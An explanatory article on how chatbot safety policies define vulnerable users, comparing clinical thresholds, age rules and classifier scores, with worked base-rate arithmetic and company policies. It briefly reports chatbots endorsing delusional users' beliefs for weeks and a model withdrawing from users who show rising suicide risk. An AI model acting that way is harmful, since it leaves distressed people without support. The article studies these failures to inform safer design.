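# Defining the vulnerable user in chatbot safety policies and classifiers

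## What makes a chatbot user vulnerable?

In debates over chatbot safety, a vulnerable user is someone more likely than most to suffer harm, or serious harm, through a chatbot because of a lasting trait, a temporary state or a situation. Chatbot companies and lawmakers want to give such users extra protection, so they have to decide who counts. Most of their definitions use a clinical threshold, an age rule or a risk score that software infers from behaviour. These definitions cover different people, and each includes some users who are in no danger and misses some who are.

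In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a short story in which a character dies by suicide, but should decline the same request from a teenager. OpenAI often cannot be sure of a user's age, so it estimates age from how the person uses ChatGPT. Altman wrote that in doubtful cases the person would get the under-18 version. The estimate may be wrong for people whose habits resemble those of another age group, so an adult novelist may be refused help and a teenager may receive it.

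Deciding that a user is vulnerable can affect more than the chatbot's reply. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on its chatbot Claude. (A classifier is a model that assigns a message, conversation or account to a category, often by using a score.) When the classifier flags a risk, the user sees a banner with helpline numbers and similar referrals, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a policy of automatically moving users with an estimated age below 18 into a version with tighter limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex. Under the same policy, OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their account to their teenager's in some high-risk situations. Meta announced its own parental alerts in July 2026, according to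 the ABC News report *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

Adults can opt in to something similar. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a scheme in which the user names another adult in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify that person, and a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send them a brief message. A mistaken message to a relative may do much more harm than a mistaken banner, which only irritates the user for a moment.

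### Trait, state and situation

Youth is a trait, and a long-standing diagnosis such as bipolar disorder can be treated as one for practical purposes. An acute suicidal crisis is a state, because it is temporary. Isolation, debt and a recent death in the family are situations, which lie mostly in a person's circumstances. These categories overlap, since bereavement is a situation that brings on grief, which is a state. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on human-centred AI agents, stresses that vulnerability can be temporary. Its examples are fatigue, grief, illness, stress and financial pressure, any of which can make an otherwise capable adult less able to judge an attempt at influence.

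According to Saltz and Leibowicz, clinicians who assess suicide risk consider diagnoses, recent stressful events such as legal trouble, social isolation, and what the person says during the assessment together, but the strongest predictors are past self-harm and suicide attempts. Most AI systems have no access to that history and must rely on the conversation, which shows a person's current state far better than their lasting traits.

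A hypothetical 26-year-old user has a long-standing diagnosis of depression and moved last month to a city where she knows nobody. She asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter. The letter goes badly, the conversation drifts to how her last job ended, and after forty minutes she mentions wishing she were dead. Clinicians call this passive suicidal ideation, as distinct from active ideation, which means thinking of ending one's life. Her brother then calls, and half an hour later she returns, calmer, and wants to fix the letter's second paragraph.

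Her diagnosis and isolation stayed the same throughout, but her state changed twice. Saltz and Leibowicz describe this kind of movement toward crisis and back toward stability, "sometimes within a single conversation". A rule tied to her diagnosis would have applied special protection to the cover letter from the first line, while one tied to her latest message would have ended that protection as soon as she returned to the second paragraph, which may have been too early.

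### Lists, layers and universal vulnerability

Research ethicists have argued over the same problem for decades, because committees that approve studies on people must decide which subjects need extra safeguards. The older approach was to list vulnerable groups. In *The Belmont Report* (1979), a founding text of American research ethics, a national commission named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. It feared that researchers would keep recruiting them because they were close at hand and easy to manipulate. But the commission also wrote that any judgment that a person lacks autonomy needs periodic review and will vary with the situation.

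The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose guidelines steer health research worldwide, has moved away from the group approach. The 2016 edition of its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* seeks to avoid what it describes as the traditional approach of labelling entire classes of people as vulnerable. Under these guidelines, ethics committees should consider the context and the characteristics that may make a particular person vulnerable, such as a limited capacity to consent or a subordinate position. The 2024 text of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki takes a similar approach, stating that the factors behind vulnerability "may be fixed or contextual and dynamic".

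Much of the theory behind this change comes from the Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna, who argued in 2009 for "layers, not labels". On her account, people are vulnerable to particular things under particular conditions, and one person may have several layers of vulnerability that come and go separately. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells her example. Being a woman does not in itself make someone vulnerable, but living in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights adds a layer. Poverty and illiteracy add more, so a rich, educated woman in the same country is less vulnerable. Later writers have refined the idea. In *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*, layers are dispositions, and a "trigger" is whatever turns a disposition into actual harm. The cover-letter writer's depression and isolation were layers in this sense, and the talk about her old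 job may have been the trigger.

Luna's side has a strong case against lists. A label stereotypes the people it covers, some of whom need no protection, and it can hurt them. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how this happens to people with mental illness. The label leads to overprotection, which keeps them out of research, and the resulting lack of knowledge leaves them worse protected than before. A list also misses people. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply both objections to chatbots. A user who is on no list may be at risk a few months later, after a divorce or a lost job. They also show how categories can overlap, with the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, manages heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the company has separate rules for the old, the ill and the isolated, it must apply either the strictest rule or the first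 that matches, and neither choice depends much on what this person needs.

Layers of vulnerability are hard to turn into a rule, because a rule needs a condition that can be checked the same way in thousands of cases. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a study of why researchers exclude psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, says that fixed categories appeal to ethics committees for this reason, but warns that they encourage box-ticking. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* acknowledge that a committee can require special protections only for a project's participants collectively, so the researchers have to attend to individuals. A chatbot company is in a similar position to the committee, but it has no researcher present to attend to each user.

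Luna herself took up the practical problem in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (2019), with a method that first identifies the layers and then evaluates them. An ethicist reviewing one study protocol can use this method, but software that applied it to every user would have to find out, or guess, who is poor, lonely or bereaved, and many users would object to the guessing. Xu and colleagues want chatbots to respond to "vulnerability situations" instead of groups, but admit that current systems cannot reliably recognise those situations.

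Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist, rejects the premise that only some people are vulnerable. She argues that everyone is vulnerable because everyone has a body that can fail and depends on others, and that the self-sufficient individual of liberal legal theory does not exist. *Familiar ethical issues amplified* gives the usual reply, taken from the bioethicist Carol Levine and colleagues, that a concept loses its usefulness once it applies to everybody. That reply seems right when the task is choosing which users to flag. Fineman's view matters more for the design of the ordinary product, since a safeguard that every user gets by default needs no classifier and stigmatises nobody. But Xu and colleagues point out that blanket restrictions on emotional conversation also take away support that isolated users have found helpful.

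Their own proposal is a compromise that is sensible in theory. Group membership raises the baseline of protection but never determines the response by itself: "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do". They defend age in particular as a starting point. With minors, they worry most that thousands of unremarkable chats may teach a child what a relationship is before the child can question the lesson. No single message would reveal this, so a system that waited for warning signs would never intervene.

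### From a concept to a rule

*The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics*, an analysis of policies and guidelines, argues that vulnerability is a concept worth keeping if it helps the people who apply it notice concerns they would otherwise miss. This responds to some critics who consider the concept empty because "harm" and "consent" already cover the concerns it flags. To apply the concept, a chatbot company must write an operational definition, a rule that turns it into something a system can observe and act on.

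- **Clinical threshold.** A person counts as vulnerable once symptoms reach a set severity, such as a given level on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured interview that clinicians use, or once a condition causes functional impairment, a reduced ability to work, study, care for oneself or keep up relationships.
- **Age rule.** Everyone under a certain age counts, usually 18. Age here is a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for the risk itself.
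- **Behavioural score.** A classifier reads messages or patterns of use and returns a number, and the company treats the user as at risk when the number is high enough.

Products often combine these definitions. For example, ChatGPT's age prediction estimates age from a user's behaviour to apply an age rule, whereas age verification confirms age with a document or a face scan. Statutes add their own definitions.

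A company must also choose what the label applies to. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish the single message, the longer exchange, several sessions together and the whole account. Many systems classify a conversation, partly because following a person over time means keeping more of that person's data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, so the result does not mean that one user in 300 is severely vulnerable. Dozens of those conversations could come from one person having a terrible month, and someone in real danger who asks only for recipes would not be counted.

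Labels on accounts fail differently, because they can miss a crisis on a new account. For *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute, which takes some of its funding from companies whose products it rates, infers that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. If so, the parents of a teenager who first turns to ChatGPT during a crisis would not be alerted.

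### Counting hits and misses

Any definition of vulnerability produces errors that can be counted. For example, a classifier might score 1,000 users from 0 to 100, when 50 of them are actually at risk. The company picks a threshold score, and its system flags everyone who reaches it as at risk.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
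| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is how common the condition is in the group, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged users who are at risk, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

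A classifier that is right about 80% of at-risk users and 90% of other users is still wrong about most of the people it flags, because the second group is nineteen times larger and 10% of it is more people than 80% of the first. The 95 users in the top row who were not at risk are the over-inclusion, and the 10 at-risk users the classifier missed are the under-inclusion.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more people at risk, and lowering it does the opposite. Suppose the company raises the threshold until the system flags only 44 people, 25 of them at risk. Positive predictive value rises to 57% and specificity to 98%, but sensitivity falls to 50%, so the system misses the other 25 people at risk.

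Positive predictive value depends on the share of users who are at risk, even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose the first threshold is applied to 1,000 users, of whom only 10 are at risk, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The system flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so positive predictive value drops to about 7%. A chatbot company therefore cannot use an accuracy figure from a psychiatric clinic, where many patients are at risk, to determine how many of its own alerts would be false.

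Using the table also requires knowing who belongs in the "at risk" column. In practice, the column is based on one of the operational definitions or on the judgments of people who read the messages. A developer who reports 80% sensitivity may mean that the classifier caught 80% of the messages that clinicians had marked as suicidal. That figure doesn't measure how many people in danger never wrote such a message.

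## When does distress cross a clinical threshold?

Psychiatrists in the United States mostly use the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) to distinguish illness from ordinary unhappiness. Its fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013. For most conditions, the manual requires that a person have enough of the listed symptoms for long enough, and that those symptoms cause serious distress or interfere with everyday life.

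A diagnosis of a major depressive episode, for example, requires low mood or a loss of interest and pleasure that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. The person must also have four other symptoms, or three if low mood and loss of interest occur together. The symptoms must cause clinically significant distress or impairment. These criteria appear in *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, the federal agency that runs a large annual survey of Americans' mental health.

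Zagaria and Zennaro (2023), in *A close look at sociality in DSM criteria*, reviewed 192 DSM-5 categories and found some version of the second requirement in 85% of them. The usual wording is "clinically significant distress or impairment in social, occupational, or other important areas of functioning". This is fairly easy to meet because either distress or impairment is enough. Someone who goes to work every day in misery qualifies, as does someone who feels fine but can no longer hold a job.

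Psychiatrists want the second requirement because most symptoms have no sharp boundary with normal experience. In *What is a mental disorder?*, Stein, Palk and Kendler (2021) defend it as a way to avoid false positives. They write that anxiety about losing a job and sadness after a parent's death are usually appropriate reactions, even when a clinician could help with them. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* describes the sociologist Allan Horwitz's argument that distress becomes disorder when an internal dysfunction keeps it going. Nobody can identify such a dysfunction from a single message, because a grieving person and a clinically depressed one may type the same sentence.

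Psychiatrists also disagree about where the threshold lies. Earlier editions of the DSM excluded many recently bereaved people from a diagnosis of depression. DSM-5 dropped that exclusion in 2013, so some mourners became eligible for a diagnosis without any change in their symptoms. Critics objected that this treated ordinary grief as an illness. Stein and colleagues report that supporters defended the change as consistent, since no similar exclusion had ever applied to people whose depression followed a romantic rejection or a serious medical problem.

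### Serious mental illness

A DSM diagnosis covers too many people for some purposes. In 1992 Congress set up a grant to help states fund community care for adults with "serious mental illness", and it told SAMHSA to define the phrase. The definition that appeared in the Federal Register (1993) covers people aged 18 or over who, at some time in the past year, had a diagnosable mental, behavioural or emotional disorder that led to functional impairment. The impairment must substantially interfere with or limit at least one major life activity. Examples include eating and bathing, managing money, taking prescribed medication, and functioning in a family or a job. Substance use disorders and developmental disorders do not count by themselves. (A parallel category, serious emotional disturbance, covers people under 18.)

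Distress alone is no longer enough under this definition, and the impairment requirement excludes about two-thirds of adults with a mental illness. SAMHSA (2026) estimates that 20.6% of American adults, about 54.6 million people, had some mental illness in 2025, but that only 6.9%, or 18.2 million, had a serious one.

These figures depend on the measuring method as well as the population. A year earlier, SAMHSA (2025) had estimated that 5.6% of adults, or 14.6 million people, had serious mental illness in 2024. Most of the 3.6 million increase comes from a change in method. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* explains that the agency replaced its statistical model with one based on DSM-5 criteria and applied it to every year from 2021. In the recalculated series, serious mental illness fell from 7.9% in 2021 to 6.9% in 2025, according to Becker's Behavioral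 Health's *US illicit drug use rose by 7.8 million people since 2021*.

A chatbot company that borrowed the federal definition would inherit choices that SAMHSA made for a grant programme. Nearly 1,200 people and groups wrote to the agency about its drafts. Some described patients who had been refused services because their disorders were not "serious" enough, while others wanted to reserve the money for the most disabling illnesses, such as schizophrenia. The agency kept the list of diagnoses broad and relied on impairment to narrow it. It also deliberately left out people who were only at risk of mental illness, including those with a history of homelessness, abuse or mental illness in the family. Leaving them out makes sense when the money is for treating people who are already ill, but a vulnerable user is someone likely to be harmed, and many of the people SAMHSA left out fit that description.

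Clinicians also find impairment the hardest part of the definition to judge. Between 2008 and 2012, clinicians interviewed a sample of the survey's respondents and rated each on the Global Assessment of Functioning (GAF), which runs from 1 to 100. A person with a disorder was classed as having a serious mental illness if they scored 50 or below, a moderate one if they scored from 51 to 59, and a mild one if they scored higher. SAMHSA reports that in regular exercises comparing interviewers' ratings with their supervisors', agreement on whether someone had any disorder averaged 99%, while agreement on the GAF score ranged from 0 to 95%. Interviewers tended to score people too low, partly because they overestimated how serious suicidal thoughts were. Extra training and quarterly calibration calls did not fix the problem, and DSM-5 dropped the scale.

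### Scoring distress and disability

Clinical interviews are expensive, so surveys use questionnaires such as the Kessler K6. Its six questions cover how often in the past 30 days respondents felt nervous, hopeless, restless or fidgety, worthless, or so depressed that nothing could cheer them up, and how often they felt that everything was an effort. Each answer scores from 0 ("none of the time") to 4 ("all of the time"), for a total of 0 to 24. Researchers usually treat a total of 13 or more as a sign of serious mental illness.

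Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Screening for serious mental illness in the general population*, tested the scale on 155 people who also had a full diagnostic interview. Its sensitivity was 36% and its specificity was 96%, so it rarely flagged people who were not seriously ill but missed nearly two-thirds of those who were. A lower threshold of 5, meant to pick up moderate distress, has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 75%, according to *Problem gambling, associations with comorbid health conditions, substance use, and behavioural addictions*. Researchers have not settled on one threshold for serious illness. *Psychological distress during the COVID-19 pandemic* lists studies that used 10 and 14 as well as 13.

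SAMHSA adopted a test that misses most cases because it wanted to count ill people and did not need to identify them. Kott, Hedden and Aldworth (2013), in *2012 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, explain that 13 was the score at which false positives and false negatives roughly cancelled out. At the current American rate, 69 of every 1,000 adults are seriously ill. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the K6 would correctly flag about 25 of the 69 and wrongly flag about 37 of the other 931. The survey would report 62 cases, which is close to the true number, despite missing 44 ill people. These errors don't cancel out for a company choosing whom to protect, because showing a banner to someone who doesn't need it does not help an ill user the test missed.

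SAMHSA eventually decided that the K6 was inadequate without a measure of impairment, so it added a short form of the World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS). The current full version, WHODAS 2.0, covers six areas: cognition, mobility, self-care, getting along with others, household and work activities, and taking part in society. People rate their difficulty in each over the past 30 days, from none to extreme. The 36-question form takes about 20 minutes and the 12-question form about five. One way of scoring converts the answers to a scale from 0 (no disability) to 100 (full disability). Users of the schedule can compare a score with population norms, but there is no standard cut-off for disability.

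The formula SAMHSA used from 2008 shows how much work impairment can do. It combined the K6 score for a person's worst month in the past year with an impairment score from 0 to 8, which counted the activities that gave the person substantial difficulty. K6 scores below 8 counted as zero, and scores from 8 to 24 became 1 to 17. With *K* for this recoded distress score and *W* for impairment, the estimated probability of serious mental illness was

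$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-4.75 + 0.2098K + 0.3839W)}}$$

SAMHSA classified people as seriously ill if *p* reached about 27%, and as having some mental illness if it reached 2.4%.

| K6 score | Impairment score | Estimated probability | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 2.4% | Some mental illness |
| 16 | 0 | 5% | Some mental illness |
| 16 | 5 | 28% | Serious mental illness |
| 24 | 0 | 23% | Some mental illness |

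In the last row, a person who gave the worst possible answer to all six questions about distress, but reported no trouble functioning, was still not classified as having serious mental illness. In the row above it, someone who just cleared the threshold had, by the formula's estimate, a 72% chance of not being seriously ill.

In 2012 SAMHSA added depression and serious thoughts of suicide to the formula, which Kott and colleagues report reduced its errors. In the new formula, suicidal thoughts multiplied a person's odds of serious mental illness by about seven, compared with 1.4 for each extra point of impairment. The agency also added age, because the old formula overcounted serious mental illness among young adults. When analysts refitted the old formula to five years of data, it estimated that 5.8% of people aged 18 to 25 had serious mental illness, while the clinical interviews suggested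 3.8%. An error like that would matter to a company with many young users.

### Asking about suicide

Neither the K6 nor the WHODAS includes a question about suicide, but the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire common in general practice, does. It covers nine symptoms over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually suggests at least moderate depression. The ninth question is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Clinicians generally follow up any answer to it above "not at all", whatever the total, because a person can report such thoughts and still score well under 10.

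That question covers a lot of ground. A person who wishes to be dead, one who is thinking of ending their life and one who self-injures without any intent to die can all give the same answer. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale separates some of these cases. Its questions about suicidal ideation follow a ladder of five levels:

1. The person wishes to be dead.
2. The person has active thoughts of suicide, but has not considered how.
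3. The person has considered how, but does not intend to act.
4. The person has some intention of acting, but no worked-out plan.
5. The person has both a plan and the intention of carrying it out.

Further questions cover past attempts and preparations, and how recent they were. Many services treat levels 4 and 5, or any suicidal behaviour in the past three months, as high risk. Saltz and Leibowicz value the scale because it gives different providers a common way to describe severity. They also report that mental-health professionals disagree about whether to assign risk levels at all. A person labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they did not mention, and one labelled high-risk may suffer in a psychiatric system they no longer need.

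### What a chat leaves out

The woman who wanted help with her cover letter told the chatbot that she wished she were dead. That is level 1 on the Columbia scale, and a clinician would immediately ask the scale's next question. If nobody asks it, her transcript will look the same whether she is at level 1 or level 5.

Questionnaires record when a symptom is absent. An answer of "none of the time" to the K6 question about hopelessness is informative, but a chatbot user who never mentions hopelessness may feel fine or may simply be talking about something else. A single message also shows little about how often someone feels distressed. One message about feeling worthless could score anything from 1 to 4 on the K6, depending on the other 29 days. Impairment is hard to judge from chat too. If a woman asks for help with a job application letter, that suggests she is coping, but she may have been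 working on the letter for three weeks and not washed in four days.

Software can look for indirect signs instead. Saltz and Leibowicz list a few that researchers have linked to suicidal thinking, such as talk of being a burden or of not belonging, heavier use of personal pronouns and more emotional words. But plenty of people who are not suicidal feel like a burden, including some who are ill or have just lost a job. These signs are more useful for deciding what to ask next than for placing anyone on a scale.

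All the questionnaires depend on honest answers, and people have reasons to hide suicidal thoughts. Many fear that disclosure will bring the police or an involuntary hospital stay. People may be more open with a chatbot because it appears private and nonjudgmental, and some users tell it things they would not tell a doctor. But a chatbot has no such advantage in learning about past self-harm and suicide attempts, the strongest predictors of risk. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that AI systems lack a safe way to ask for medical history that would comply with American health-privacy law. Even with a full history, it would be very hard to predict who will later attempt suicide.

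### Should a chatbot ask the questions itself?

If the main problem is that nobody asks, the chatbot could ask. In suicide prevention, an approach called QPR (question, persuade, refer) already trains members of the public to ask someone directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, and then to steer them towards help. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots might play the same role. They would reach people whom clinicians do not. SAMHSA found that about half of American adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2025. A direct question could also give people who meant nothing by a dark remark a chance to say so.

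Researchers tested these instruments in surveys and clinical interviews, and the scores may not carry over to chatbot conversations because the setting can affect the answers. After SAMHSA changed the questions around the K6 in 2004, it worried that the new context was altering people's responses, and for three years it called a high score serious psychological distress instead of serious mental illness. Forty minutes of conversation with a sympathetic chatbot could raise the same doubt, so a K6 score obtained that way would need its own testing before anyone relied on the threshold of 13.

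Another worry is how the chatbot will respond to the answer. A trained volunteer who hears that someone has a plan can stay with them and find help. Chatbots have often done worse. A 2025 study by Judd and colleagues, summarised by Saltz and Leibowicz, found that an open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of suicide risk. A chatbot that asks a frightening question and then withdraws may leave the person worse off than one that never asked. Some users would also learn to answer no when the truth is yes. The answers would be sensitive health data, and chatbots generally lack the legal confidentiality that covers a doctor's notes.

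These objections are strong against routine screening. Giving the K6 to everyone who wants help with a cover letter would annoy millions of people and, at the usual threshold, still miss most of those with a serious mental illness. The objections are much weaker once a user has raised the subject. When someone tells a chatbot that they wish they were dead, asking directly whether they are thinking of ending their life provides information that the chatbot can't get by reading more of their messages. The chatbot should be able to respond properly to a yes before it asks.

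### OpenAI's three taxonomies

OpenAI adapted clinical ideas for ChatGPT differently. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, covering three areas. They set out what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and should not respond. OpenAI drafts the definitions, has outside mental-health experts review them, trains the model accordingly and then measures the results.

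- **Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms.** This includes less severe signs, such as an isolated delusion.
- **Suicide and self-harm.** This covers signs that a user may be having such thoughts, including indirect ones that add up over a conversation.
- **Emotional reliance.** This covers possible signs of an exclusive attachment to the model that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

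Each area has a different kind of threshold. For psychosis and mania, symptoms are enough, even without distress or impairment. The threshold for emotional reliance is close to the DSM's impairment requirement, since heavy use becomes a concern when it damages the rest of a person's life. The suicide category has more than one threshold. When OpenAI estimates how many users are affected, it counts explicit signs of possible planning or intent, which belong near the top of the Columbia scale. When it counts messages, it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent. The message count would probably include the cover-letter writer's remark, but the user estimate would not include her.

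Depression has no category of its own, though it is far more common than psychosis. OpenAI says its existing work on suicide and self-harm already covered depression in its most acute form. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, because suicide is the most urgent danger of depression and a separate category would have included a huge number of unhappy but safe users. But the three areas do not clearly cover someone so depressed that they have stopped eating properly or answering the phone if they never mention death, show no sign of psychosis and have no special attachment to ChatGPT. That person could well have a serious mental illness under the federal definition.

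More than 170 clinicians helped with this work. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to serious mental-health situations and judged whether each was desirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. Experts therefore often differ over what a chatbot should say to someone in distress. These ratings do not test whether ChatGPT can recognise people at risk. They also do not measure how often clinicians would agree that a particular user was in danger, which is what a definition of vulnerability needs.

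The automated tests also focus on the model's replies. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), another AI model checked whether ChatGPT's replies broke the company's rules. On the mental-health test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the August 2025 version to 93% for the October one, and on emotional reliance it rose from 51% to 98%. OpenAI was testing its own product, on cases it had picked because earlier models handled them badly. The gains in reply quality are large, but they don't show how many delusional users the model would fail to notice.

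### Is impairment a good test?

Requiring impairment would suit a company that does not want to treat every sad user as a patient. The rule would not flag a widower who writes to a chatbot every night about his wife but goes to work and sees his children, or a student who panics before exams but still takes them. Distress is common, and most people get through it without special handling. A rule based only on how bad people felt would flag many of them. At its lower threshold, for example, the K6 flags a quarter of the people who don't have the condition.

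The test can fail where the danger is greatest, because a person can go to work, pay the rent and answer emails while planning suicide. Earlier editions of the DSM allowed for this by including a significantly increased risk of death, alongside distress and disability, in their general definition of mental disorder. DSM-5's definition mentions only distress and disability. The GAF scale also made some allowance, because its descriptions included suicide risk and SAMHSA's interviewers recorded whichever was worse, the person's symptoms or their functioning. DSM-5 dropped the scale partly because it mixed symptoms, risk and disability. WHODAS 2.0 avoids that problem by measuring only disability, but it would be more dangerous for a chatbot company to rely on, since a suicidal user who was still functioning could get a good score.

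A threshold that requires distress or impairment can also miss people who are losing touch with reality. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* gives the example of a person with schizophrenia who hears commands from God but functions well and feels no distress. Someone in the early stages of a delusion may feel better than they have in years, and mania often feels wonderful at first. If a policy requires impairment, it will protect these users only after the harm it was meant to prevent, and by then the chatbot may have spent weeks agreeing with them. But symptoms alone are an imperfect guide too. Stein and colleagues point out that many people hear voices without having a serious mental disorder, and some have formed support groups that reject the idea that they are ill.

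Psychiatrists hesitate to diagnose people whose harm is still only a possibility, for fear of overdiagnosis. A chatbot company has less reason to hesitate if all it does is make the chatbot more careful about endorsing strange beliefs, because users will soon forget a slightly more sceptical reply, while a mistaken diagnosis can follow them for years. So suicidal intent and signs of psychosis should count whether or not the user is coping. Impairment is more useful for slower problems such as emotional reliance, where long hours with a chatbot may be harmless for one person and ruinous for another. Impairment would also help identify severely depressed users who never mention suicide, but it is hard for a chatbot to detect, because people who have stopped washing or opening their post seldom mention it while asking for help with something else.

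## How well do age rules pick out users at risk?

An age rule lets a chatbot company avoid most of the arguments about distress and impairment. A date of birth is a plain fact that the company can check without asking about anyone's health, and the law already treats most people as adults from 18. It is less clear how well age predicts risk.

### Reasons to use age

The usual argument for age rules starts with adolescent development. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in perceiving risk, controlling impulses, responding to peers and regulating emotion. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), child development experts say that adults also treat chatbots as people and form unhealthy attachments to them, but that teenagers may be more susceptible because their brains are still developing.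 Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, according to a 2025 news story from the radio station KPUG.

Children also depend on adults, which limits what they can do about a problem. A 14-year-old in trouble usually cannot pay for a therapist or move out. Because of this dependence, most children have a parent whom a company can alert, but that doesn't work for every child. One character that safety testers invented to test ChatGPT is a suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father and warns the chatbot that contacting him would put her in danger.

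A cutoff at age 18 is also easy to explain. Users know whether they are above or below it, whereas they can't see a hidden risk score, and a regulator can check whether a company has followed its own rule. Lawmakers have set similar cutoffs in statutes on minors.

### What an age line misses

Most minors are not in crisis. Common Sense Media (2025) reports that 20% of young people have mental health conditions, so a rule that covers all of them includes four without such a condition for every one who has one. SAMHSA estimated a similar rate among adults, 20.6% of whom had some mental illness in 2025. The two figures may not count the same conditions, but on these numbers, knowing whether a user is a minor or an adult gives almost no information about whether they are mentally ill.

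Most users in crisis are probably adults, because most users are adults. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). About 100 million teenagers use it each week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Minors would then make up about a tenth of users. If they were as likely as adults to be in crisis, about 90% of users in crisis would be adults.

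Suppose instead that minors face three times the adult risk, with 3% of minors and 1% of adults going through a crisis in a given year. Three million minors and nine million adults would then have a crisis that year. The age rule would identify them with a sensitivity of 25% and a positive predictive value of 3%. Minors would need nine times the adult risk for the rule to identify even half of the people in crisis.

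The age cutoff is also arbitrary for users close to it. Another of the testers' characters, Vivian, is 17 and has spent time in residential treatment for an eating disorder. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account leaves the teen version of ChatGPT when a verified date of birth shows that the user has turned 18. A real user like Vivian would lose the teen version's extra limits on content about dieting and body image on her 18th birthday, even though her illness hadn't changed.

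Age is a better guide to gradual harms, such as the effect on a child's idea of relationships that worried Xu and colleagues. If the danger comes from being young and impressionable, an age rule covers the right people. Age is a much weaker guide to which users are currently suicidal.

### Keeping minors out, or giving them another version

Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18 because, it says, younger users are at greater risk of adverse effects. Users affirm their age when they open an account. If someone later mentions being under 18, classifiers flag the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. It has also said it is developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor.

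Anthropic also gets age information from app stores, which laws in certain American states now require to verify ages and share them with developers. Claude's mobile app uses this information to turn minors away, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. A privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 also requires verification "in certain circumstances", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, so most adults may never face a check. Yoti handles the age checks, according to SQ Magazine.

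Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, used to offer teenagers and adults the same kind of chat. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Fortune, 2025). It first limited them to two hours a day, and introduced an age-assurance system to sort users into age brackets. The ban began on November 25, 2025. Teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

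ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are open to teenagers, but *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age limits on chatbots, lists all three among the services that prohibit children under 13. However, Google has privacy settings for Gemini users under 13, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Gemini with Teen Protections* mentions a version for them. For signed-in minors, Google adds filters meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have emotions. According to Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, the company estimates whether account holders are under 18 from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch, and adults can correct a mistake by verifying their age.

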